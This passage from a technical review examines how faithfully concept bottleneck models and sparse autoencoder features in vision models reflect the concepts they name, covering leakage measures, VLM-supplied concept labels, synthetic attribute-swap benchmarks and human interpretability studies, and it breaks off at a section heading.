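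CTL stands for concept-task leakage. A companion measure calculates how much more information two concepts' scores contain about each other than the concepts' labels do. The training penalty is the square of $\Delta_i / H(y)$, without the cut-off at zero, so it also applies when a score contains too little class information. The researchers estimate the mutual information with smooth curves instead of counts because training needs a quantity that changes gradually.

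Their example is the concept "athletic performance" in a model that sorts news articles into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the concept's scores were highest for sport, as they should be, but they also differed clearly between the other three classes. Nothing in the concept justifies a higher score for food than for music. By the end of training, the score distributions for music, food and technology were almost the same.

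On this task, the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, and accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty doesn't target it. Replacing the linear final classifier with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145. Moreau and colleagues suggest that training is less likely to put hidden information in the concept layer when the classifier is more flexible. A reader can still inspect each curve, but this takes more effort than reading one weight.

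Sorting news into four categories is an easy task, and the concept layer lowered accuracy more on birds. With 15 of the 200 species, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy, against 91.3% for the same CLIP model without a concept layer. Three other CBMs reached 66 to 70%. The inputs included text descriptions written from each bird's attributes, so these figures are not comparable with ordinary image classification. With a larger CLIP model, f-CBM reached 85.3% with a CTL of 0.045. A simpler CBM, whose final classifier learned only from the concept labels, had a lower accuracy of 72.3% but also a lower CTL of 0.025.

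CTL also has limitations. It examines one score at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when scores are combined, as with random directions. It compares the amount of information, not its content, so a unit called "yellow belly" that detects black caps could have a CTL of zero if the two features are equally informative about the species. CTL also uses the concept labels as its reference. For both the news articles and the birds, those labels came from pretrained encoders' similarity scores, so any class information already in those scores counts as part of the concept, and the penalty does not remove it.

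## Whether concept scores match the concepts they name

The leakage penalties described so far treat the concept labels as correct, but in a VLM-supervised CBM, the VLM that supplies those labels may mislabel a white belly as yellow. The concept layer then learns the mistake, yet the final classifier can still predict the right species because it only needs scores that differ between classes. To check concept faithfulness, researchers need images whose concepts they know from another source, such as human annotators or the program that generated the images.

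### One vocabulary, different labellers

Debole and colleagues trained five CBMs on shared vocabularies, so that every concept score had a reference label. One model learned from the datasets' own labels. LaBo and Label-free CBM used CLIP, and VLG-CBM used the object detector Grounding DINO. For the fifth, a simple baseline, they asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal language model, whether each concept was present in each training image. If the model gave no usable answer after a second request, they recorded the concept as absent.

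The tasks were to say whether a Shapes3d picture contained a red pill, to predict gender on CelebA, and to name the species on CUB. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. Each model's figures are the same in both versions.

Debole and colleagues compared the VLMs' labels with the reference labels before looking at the trained models. Precision is the share of a VLM's labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.

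| Labeller | Shapes3d precision | Recall | CelebA precision | Recall | Birds precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% | 30% | 58% | 65% | 53% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% | 64% | 56% | 54% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% | 13% | 69% | 67% | 92% | 66% |

These are macro averages, which normally weight "present" and "absent" equally, so guessing on yes-or-no concepts gives a recall of about 50%. CLIP returns similarities instead of yes-or-no answers, so the researchers fitted a cut-off for each concept using reference labels from part of the test set. Even with these fitted cut-offs, CLIP's 58% on birds is little better than guessing.

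The bird labels from the other two VLMs look much better, but LLaVA's scores may overstate how well it recognizes concepts in images. Its prompt included the image's class, so it could answer partly from what it had learned about the species from text. That would be enough to match the reference labels, which describe species, not individual photographs. All three VLMs did badly on Shapes3d, and Debole and colleagues suspect this is because the synthetic images were unfamiliar to the models.

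### Right classes from wrong concepts

The next table gives the results for the trained models. Class F1 combines precision and recall on the classification task. Concept AUC is meant to measure how well the concept scores rank images. For "yellow belly", it is the probability that an image showing a yellow belly gets a higher score than one that does not. A perfect ranking gives 1, and scores unrelated to the concept give 0.5. The last three columns measure concept quality and are explained below. Higher is better for disentanglement, and lower is better for LEAK and impurity.

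| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
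| | LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Birds | Reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
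| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Label-free CBM predicts the class almost as well as the model trained with reference labels on Shapes3d and birds, and better on CelebA, but its concepts are far less accurate on all three datasets. The accuracy of VLG-CBM's concepts depends heavily on the quality of its labels. On birds, where Grounding DINO's labels were good, its concept AUC is 0.79, fairly close to the 0.91 of the model trained with reference labels. On the other two datasets, its concept AUC is 0.24 and 0.32.

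Most of the AUC values for VLM-supervised models are below 0.5. An AUC of 0.25 would mean that images without the concept scored higher than images with it three times out of four, and reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.75. It is hard to see why several models with different labellers would rank images in the wrong order for so many concepts. Debole and colleagues define the measure as the area under the ROC curve, the usual meaning of AUC, and do not explain the low values.

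The numbers look more like average precision, a related measure that also rewards ranking true cases first. Under average precision, guessing scores about the share of images that show the concept. Every Shapes3d image shows five of the 42 concepts (one each for floor colour, wall colour, object colour, size and shape), so guessing would average about 0.12. A second study, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, supports this reading. It reports average precision on CelebA of 40% for Label-free CBM, 27% for VLG-CBM and 70% for a CBM trained on human labels, close to the 0.41, 0.32 and 0.75 in the table. If the numbers are average precision, the VLM-supervised models do better than guessing but still score lower than the model with reference labels.

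The models also differ in their encoders. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the models trained on reference labels and on LLaVA's labels used ResNet-18, a small network, while the others used CLIP. On birds, every model except LaBo used a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise the same species. This difference probably explains LaBo's low class F1. In the bird model trained on reference labels, the concept layer receives that network's 200 outputs, one per species. The model's concept AUC of 0.91 could therefore come largely from recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes.

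### Leakage, disentanglement and impurity

LEAK measures whether concept scores predict the class better than the true concepts do. Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their reference labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For each $\ell$ from 1 to the number of concepts $k$, they train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the reference labels and the other using the model's scores. The gap is the difference in class F1, and LEAK averages the positive gaps:

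$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell,\, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell) .$$

Dividing by $Z$, the average room for improvement, makes the maximum 1. Suppose a model has three concepts, and the reference labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as concepts are added. If the model's scores give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85, the gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as zero, so the average gap is 0.167. The average room for improvement is 0.333, so LEAK is 0.167/0.333, or 0.5.

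In a test on simulated data, random or noisy concepts scored at most 0.02, while concepts that encoded the class with little noise scored 0.96. On CelebA, the high values make sense for VLM-supervised models, because CLIP's similarity between a face and "wearing lipstick" may well depend on whether the face looks like a woman's, with or without lipstick. The LEAK of 0.99 for the model with LLaVA labels is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. It requires nearly perfect gender predictions from almost every subset of the model's scores, but the model's own class F1 is only 0.95.

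Near-zero LEAK values on birds do not rule out leakage. The reference labels describe whole species, so even a fairly small set of them separates the classes well, leaving little room for a model's scores to do better. Label-free CBM reaches a class F1 of 0.68 on birds although its concept scores barely match their names, so its information about the species must come from something other than the named attributes. LEAK does not detect that information. Debole and colleagues point out that models with poor class predictions also get low LEAK values, as VLG-CBM does on Shapes3d.

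Disentanglement asks whether each score is informative about only one concept. A random forest, a model built from many decision trees, predicts the reference concepts from the scores. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of score $i$'s importance that goes to predicting concept $j$. Then

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij} \log_k P_{ij} ,$$

which is 1 if the score helps to predict one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The formula does not check that the one concept is the right one, so a "yellow belly" score that predicted only black crowns would still get 1. Impurity allows for concepts that naturally occur together, such as lipstick and heavy makeup. It compares how the model's scores predict the concepts with how the reference labels predict one another, and it is 0 if the two patterns are the same.

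The forests also show which concepts get mixed up. In Label-free CBM and LaBo on Shapes3d, the score for "green object" also responds to green and lime floors and walls, and the scores contain little information about the object's shape. On CelebA, LLaVA's labels produce a "wearing lipstick" score that also reflects arched eyebrows, pointy noses, rosy cheeks and necklaces.

For the 2026 version, Debole and colleagues compared the measures across 75 trained models. Concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so models that predicted concepts less accurately usually mixed them together more. LEAK rose with class F1 on the bird dataset (correlation 0.97), but not on the other two datasets. In the preprint, they concluded that poor labels lead to more leakage, depending on the dataset. In the journal version, they added that the results do not show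 a direct correlation between label quality and leakage.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A VLM's labels can contain many mistakes without spoiling the concept layer, as long as the mistakes follow no pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive this for a linear concept layer trained with one of the usual losses. Let $z$ be the embedding, $c$ the true label, $\tilde{c}$ the VLM's label and $\hat{c}$ the score. Training on the VLM's labels stops when the remaining errors are unrelated to the embedding:

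$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\, z\big] = 0 .$$

Training on the true labels would stop when $\mathbb{E}[(\hat{c} - c)\,z] = 0$. Adding and subtracting $\tilde{c}$ shows how far the trained layer is from meeting that condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - c)\, z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c)\, z\big] .$$

The right-hand side contains only the VLM's errors and the embedding. It is zero if the labels are perfect or the errors are uncorrelated with the embedding. If a VLM reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors correlate strongly with the embedding's information about water, so the "boat" score partly measures water.

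Random flips do not make this quantity exactly zero, because they systematically lower the labels where the concept is present and raise them where it is absent. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, images with the concept have an average label of 0.75 and images without it 0.25. In a simple linear regression, this moves the scores closer together but keeps their order, so they can still be used to identify which images show the concept.

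Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the argument on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They computed the class once with each model's learned final classifier and once with the correct rule for combining true concepts into a class. The rule works only if the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after. Guessing would be correct 2.8% of the time.

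| Source of concept labels | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Post-hoc CBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | Label-free CBM | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | Label-free CBM | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 with text | Label-free CBM | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

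The model trained on randomly flipped labels recovered the concepts almost perfectly. VLG-CBM's own classifier labeled every image correctly, but applying the correct rule to its concept scores gave the right class for only 4% of images. The classifier had evidently learned to use scores that no longer matched their concept names, so a person relying on those names would misclassify nearly every image.

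VLG-CBM's concept accuracy of 85% doesn't reveal this failure. Each image shows one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from it, and a model that rarely detects anything is usually right. Grounding DINO struggled to detect these concepts, though it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. It probably struggled because it had learned from natural photographs, and the test pictures show geometric shapes on a white background.

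The study also measures the cosine similarity between each learned concept vector and a reference direction. This measure is of limited use because a model can score low on it and still identify concepts correctly. The model trained on randomly flipped labels had a similarity of only 0.02, which means its vectors were nearly perpendicular to the reference, yet it identified 98% of the concepts correctly. VLG-CBM also had a similarity of 0.02.

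To find systematic errors, Schmalwasser and colleagues calculate the correlation between a concept's label errors and each number in the embedding, then average the absolute values. Errors from all three VLMs correlated with the embedding on Elements and on the 50 bird attributes they examined, while randomly flipped labels showed almost no correlation. They suggest choosing the VLM with the lowest average. On Elements, that is Grounding DINO at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155.

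That is the reverse of their order under the correct rule. The three averages are very close, and they ignore the size of the errors, which matters just as much in the derivation. Calculating the metric also requires true concept labels, and a designer who has those could measure the VLM's accuracy directly. The metric is better suited to diagnosing why a concept went wrong than to choosing a labeller.

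### Concepts learned from other images

Post-hoc CBMs can avoid VLM labels by learning each concept from example images in another dataset. The labels may then be perfect, but the images may look different. A "striped" direction learned from fabrics might not detect stripes on a wing. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known result about learning on one set of images and predicting on another. With $J$ for the average absolute error of the concept scores, it reads

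$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{examples}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda .$$

Here $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single concept layer on both sets. The remaining term, $\hat{d}$, measures how different the two sets are. To estimate it, the researchers train a classifier to tell from an embedding which set an image belongs to. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, then

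$$\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon) .$$

If the classifier can only guess, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\hat{d}$ is 0. If it separates the sets perfectly, $\hat{d}$ is 2 and the bound adds 1 to the error. The bound is then uninformative for scores between 0 and 1, because their error can't exceed 1 anyway. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both sets. This shared meaning implies that a correct rule exists, but a linear layer on a particular embedding may be unable to express it.

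The estimate works better for comparing example sets. Its correlation with the actual increase in error was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 on birds, where the comparison was between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with labelled concepts. Calculating $\hat{d}$ requires no concept labels for the task's own images, so a designer can use it to check concepts borrowed from elsewhere before trusting them.

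In the Elements results, concept vectors learned from abstract patterns transferred poorly to the task's images, where their accuracy was 77%, compared with 98% on held-out patterns. The learned classifier still classified every image correctly, while the correct rule was only 21% accurate. When the vectors were learned from scenes of several objects that all shared the concept, concept accuracy fell to 70%, but the correct rule reached 99%. The scores had probably kept their order within each group of shapes, colours or textures, while the cut-off between "present" and "absent" had moved. A reader could then identify the right colour by comparing the scores for red and blue, but would often be misled by the individual present-or-absent labels.

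### Changing one attribute of a bird

Most tests on photographs cannot show whether a model detects an attribute or infers it from the species. Nearly every blue jay has a blue crown, so a model can get "blue crown" right by recognising the species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 38,400 synthetic images of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. In an example from the paper, a CBM shown such a bird returned exactly the same concepts as for an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

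Image generators have the same difficulty as the classifier. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, FLUX drew an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures side by side from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that is easier to draw with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each picture. At first, the method replaces both predictions with their average across the whole picture. Later, it averages them only where they are similar, and each picture keeps its own prediction where they differ most. The averaging stops before generation ends. This process transfers the yellow crown to the blue jay, and the method discards the second picture.

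The researchers kept 33 species that FLUX could draw reliably, then made 500 images for each combination of species and new attribute. A multimodal language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, checked whether the new attribute was visible, and the researchers kept the 50 images for each combination on which it was most confident. Human annotators then examined 40 images for each attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that fell below 90%. The final set has 32 new attributes in 768 combinations.

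The CBMs that Bader and colleagues tested could not reliably detect the new attribute, even though human annotators had confirmed it was visible. Poor VLM labels cannot fully explain this, because some of these CBMs were trained on human labels of individual photographs. If every blue jay in the training set has a blue crown, a model can match the correct "blue crown" labels for those photographs by recognizing the bird instead of the crown. Several VLMs that other CBMs build on were also unreliable.

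The pictures are artificial, and the filter favoured images that were easy for one particular VLM. Neither fact explains the result well, because people recognised the changes and easy images should help other models too. The birds are also unlike any the CBMs were trained on, which is a fair objection to using SUB as a measure of everyday accuracy. But a concept score is most useful when a bird does not look like its species, because readers can already infer a typical bird's attributes from the species name.

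### Looking at the right part of the image

Another way to test a concept score is to find the part of the image that produced it. A "yellow belly" score that depends on the head is suspect even when it is correct. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* trains a CBM, called EA-CBM, to use the right region. CLIP's image encoder produces an embedding $F(p)$ for each of 256 patches $p$, and each concept $c$ has its own weights $w_c$ and offset $b_c$. The concept score is an average over the patches:

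$$\hat{c}_c = \frac{1}{256} \sum_{p} \big( w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c \big) .$$

The terms of this sum form a map of where the score comes from. Human annotators outline the relevant parts of the training images, and three extra losses use the outlines. The first makes the average embedding inside an outline match the weights of its own concept better than those of other concepts. The second rewards positive evidence inside the outline and penalises it outside. The third trains the score to fall more when the method blurs out the outlined part than when it blurs out another part of similar size. This loss matters because a patch embedding can contain information from elsewhere in the image. After training, the model needs only the image, without outlines.

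The paper uses the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) to check whether each concept score comes from the right part of the image. The CTS centres a window of 90 by 90 pixels on the point that contributes most to the concept score, and counts a hit if the window touches the annotated region. The window covers about a sixth of the image, so a point just outside the region can still count as a hit. Each table cell gives the average precision of the concept scores, followed by the CTS. All four models use the same large CLIP encoder.

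| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | CBM with human labels | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 11% / 56% | 37% / 30% | 58% / 52% | 88% / 83% |
| Animals and vehicles (Pascal-Part) | 42% / 58% | 81% / 57% | 84% / 56% | 90% / 90% |
| Monuments (MonuMAI) | 21% / 64% | 40% / 45% | 57% / 65% | 81% / 91% |
| Invented birds (FunnyBirds) | 23% / 67% | 89% / 62% | 67% / 88% | 99% / 99% |
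| Real birds (CUB) | 18% / 34% | 20% / 22% | 28% / 56% | 32% / 98% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 40% / 91% | 27% / 18% | 70% / 86% | 73% / 100% |

The first three columns, which come from a stronger encoder and more datasets, broadly confirm what Debole and colleagues found. Human labels gave more accurate concepts than either VLM-supervised method on five of the six datasets. The exception is FunnyBirds, whose species are defined by their parts, so a labeller that works from a list of each species' attributes can be right about nearly every image. The low precision of all four models on real birds probably reflects noisy human labels for individual photographs.

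EA-CBM has the highest CTS in every comparison, but it was trained for this, and most of the other models had no outlines to learn from. The effect of removing its three region losses is more informative. On real birds, CTS drops from 98% to 18%, while average precision goes from 32.0% to 32.8% and species accuracy from 85.9% to 86.2%. A model can therefore do equally well on both of the usual accuracy measures while relying almost entirely on the wrong parts of the image.

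Blurring tests support the claim that EA-CBM depends on the regions it identifies. Blurring the relevant region lowered the concept score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while blurring another region lowered it by at most 0.21. At the low end of that range, the two effects are hardly different. The tests did not include the SUB dataset, where using the right region should help most.

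A concept score that is tied to part of the image can still fail to match its concept if the training labels come from the class. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou et al., 2026) gives each concept its own attention mechanism, which learns which image patches to use. But the training counts a concept as present whenever it is associated with the image's class. A blue jay with a yellow crown would count as an example of "blue crown", and the attention mechanism could learn to use whatever patches identify a blue jay.

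### Stronger labellers and a few human labels

Debole and colleagues tested VLMs that were already small or old when their study appeared, and left larger models for later because of the computing cost. That cost is now less of an obstacle, since De Santis and colleagues paid only cents per concept for GPT-4.1 labels. Current multimodal models should make fewer labelling mistakes than LLaVA-Phi3, and probably fewer systematic ones, but none of these studies measures how much a current model would improve the concept scores.

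The best indication comes from the preparation of SUB, for which Bader and colleagues asked InternVL-2.5-8B multiple-choice questions about the photographs in CUB, such as which of several colours a bird's eyes were. With a suitable confidence threshold, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with the human labels at least 90% of the time on 45 of CUB's 312 attributes. Some of the disagreements must be mistakes by the crowdworkers who labelled the photographs.

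Better labels would fix the failures on Elements, where the detector missed plainly visible concepts. They would help less with birds like those in SUB, because the CBMs trained on human labels also failed there. Those models need training images in which attributes vary independently of the species, or information about where each attribute appears in the image.

A small amount of human work can supply the second. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* reports an experiment in which EA-CBM received concept labels and outlines for only 5% of the training images and only class labels for the rest. Its CTS was between 68% and nearly 100%, compared with 13 to 62% for the same model without the region losses. It also beat the best rival on every dataset, by 3 to 29 points, although some of those rivals had concept labels for every image. Class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated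 version. Concept precision still improved as the share of labelled images grew, so 5% was enough to train the model to use the right image regions but not to make its scores as accurate as possible. A VLM could label the other 95%, but the experiment did not test this.

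## Whether people can recognise the features of pretrained models

Each score in a CBM is labelled with a concept, though the label may be wrong. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) start without labels, so they can explain a pretrained model only if someone can work out what each one responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this for six models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

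### A flaw in earlier tests

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a forced-choice task to compare nine models. Participants studied images that activated a unit of the network strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images also activated it strongly. Neither larger models and datasets nor different architectures and training schemes made the units easier to interpret.

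Participants could pass this test by elimination. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new images does too, the other is probably the answer, whatever the unit detects. To measure this, Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

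In the original study, ResNet-50 looked slightly more interpretable than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, at about 26 points above its baseline against 23 for ResNet-50. Subtracting a baseline is a crude correction, but a three-point difference cannot support a ranking when the baselines differ by six points.

Multiple-choice tests of feature names have a related weakness. Benou and Riklin Raviv ran a study with 32 people, part of which compared two methods of naming 15 features. For each feature, participants chose between a label from each method, a random label and "none of the above". They preferred the labels from Benou and Riklin Raviv's method, but people can choose a label just because the other options are worse.

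### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two open tasks. They used two transformers trained on class labels, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, and four foundation models the same size as ViT-B: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. They trained an SAE on each model's final patch embeddings for the ImageNet training images. Each SAE had 7,680 features, except the one for ViT-S, which had 3,840.

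To find features that matter for classification, the researchers trained a linear probe on each model and picked 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the probe's prediction, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

Participants saw each feature as a synthetic image generated to activate it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In the first task they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The resulting score is called localizability. Let $p$ be the share of the new photograph's heatmap that is no hotter than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share that is no hotter than the heatmap's average value. The score is

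$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a feature is active in a small area, so that 80% of the heatmap is below the average heat, a click on a point hotter than 95% of the heatmap scores 0.875, and a click on a point hotter than 40% scores 0.25. A click on a point of exactly average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance for every feature and model.

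This differs somewhat from the score for random clicking. Clicks spread evenly over the picture average $0.75 - p_\mu/2$, which is 0.5 when $p_\mu$ is 0.5 but only 0.35 in the example above. The formula therefore gives small, concentrated features no advantage. But people don't click at random. Someone who understood nothing about a feature might still score above 0.5 by clicking on the main object, and the paper reports no control with uninformative examples for this task.

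In the second task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between the description and the nine photographs, cropped to where the feature was most active. Agreement is the text-encoder similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

### Which features people recognised

The table gives each model's median score, with localizability multiplied by 100.

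| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on the first three measures. ViT-S barely beat CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability but clearly beat them on agreement. The plausibility scores look close together because CLIP similarities cover a narrow range. Descriptions paired with crops from other features averaged 0.19, so ViT-B scored 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063 above.

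Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone understands a feature. This matters for DINO-QPM because people have to interpret its features from activation maps. Those features come from further training on class labels, so they may be easier to recognise than the ones tested here, but DINO-QPM's automatic scores would not show whether people were wrongly confident about them.

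The best predictor of interpretability was how local a feature is, meaning how far its activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, Colin and colleagues measure this as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

With four pixels, $H$ is 1 if only one is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are. Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. People can match a concentrated feature to something definite, such as a wheel or a beak, but for a diffuse one they have to guess what large areas of different pictures have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

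Models that group things into broad categories as people do tended to have more interpretable features. This agreement with people had a correlation with localizability of 0.84 on one dataset of human similarity judgements and 0.71 on another, though the second was not statistically significant. Agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as how alike two butterfly species are, had no clear relationship with interpretability.

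Task performance did not predict interpretability either. Localizability correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with scene segmentation accuracy and 0.12 with the ability to tell which patches belong to the same object. None of these correlations is significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely independent of performance. But with six models, only correlations stronger than about ±0.81 would be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate trade-off. The results do show that a more accurate model need not have more readable features.

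### How far to trust the ranking

The size of ViT-B's lead over the best foundation models depends on how the heatmaps are produced. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from about 6 points to about 1.5, and ViT-S fell below both. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind ViT-B, so the evidence that they are harder to interpret is stronger than it is for DINOv3 and CLIP. In the description task, which does not use the clicks, ViT-B beat the other models of its size with all seven image-text encoders that the researchers used to score plausibility.

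The SAEs also explained different shares of the variance in the models' embeddings, from 72% for ViT-B to 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues reply that the share is the same for ViT-S and ViT-B, yet the two models differ by almost six points on localizability. However, ViT-B has the most recognisable features, and its SAE left out 28% of the variance. If the missing part is harder to interpret, the results overstate ViT-B's lead.

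ImageNet is another possible source of bias. It supplied the images for training the SAEs, the photographs for selecting features and the classes that determined which features counted as important. The supervised models learned to sort pictures into object classes, so their features may fit ImageNet's objects better than the features of models trained on captions or on crops of the same photograph. The models could rank differently on x-rays or satellite images.

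The study covers only the last layer, which is the one a linear probe uses, and almost all the models are the same size. It shows that people often misread SAE features, but because it includes no CBM, it does not show whether they would understand concept scores better. The choice of model matters when explaining a pretrained model without a concept layer, and CLIP and DINOv3 are the better candidates among these four.

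### Matching features to human labels

Existing annotations offer a cheaper test than studies with people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, ECCV 2026) compared SAE features of CLIP and DINOv2 with the bird attributes in CUB and the object labels in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

For each attribute, they look for the feature whose active images best match the images labelled with that attribute, as measured by F1. They also try small groups of features, adding one at a time and counting the group as active if any member is. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a yellow belly, one feature is active on images 1 and 2, and another is active on images 3, 4 and 5. The features have F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.57 separately, and 0.89 together. Groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than single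 features. Grouping works when an SAE has split an attribute into cases, such as the yellow bellies of different species. It works less well for the paper's example, in which "striped belly" is split into a feature for stripes and one for bellies, because the group would also be active on plain bellies and striped wings.

To expose features that merely detect a species that usually has the attribute, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for instance turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept 2,933 pairs of pictures. They made another 2,534 pairs by removing one kind of object from a scene. Their score for the bird pairs is

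$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features for the new attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the same for the old attribute. It is high if the features for "spotted" switch on and those for "plain" switch off.

On the bird labels, every SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings with attribute labels. The encoders contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate as features. Some of the gap may come from probes using the species as a clue, but the gap suggests that directions learned from labelled examples, as in Post-hoc CBM, can capture concepts that an SAE misses. Some SAE features also only roughly match a concept. One that matched "sports ball" was most active on tennis scenes, including a picture with no ball.

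Larger dictionaries sometimes gave worse results. For one common type of SAE trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. However, they trained only on CUB and COCO, and on CUB some SAEs also got worse at reconstruction as their dictionaries grew, which suggests overfitting. The recommendation may not apply to an SAE trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet.

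Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that the edit had not touched. The features matched to those attributes changed state in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on everyday scenes. They consider this low, but with 312 attributes, a rate of 21% means that someone comparing two nearly identical birds could see dozens of features change with no visible cause.

### Comparing with random features

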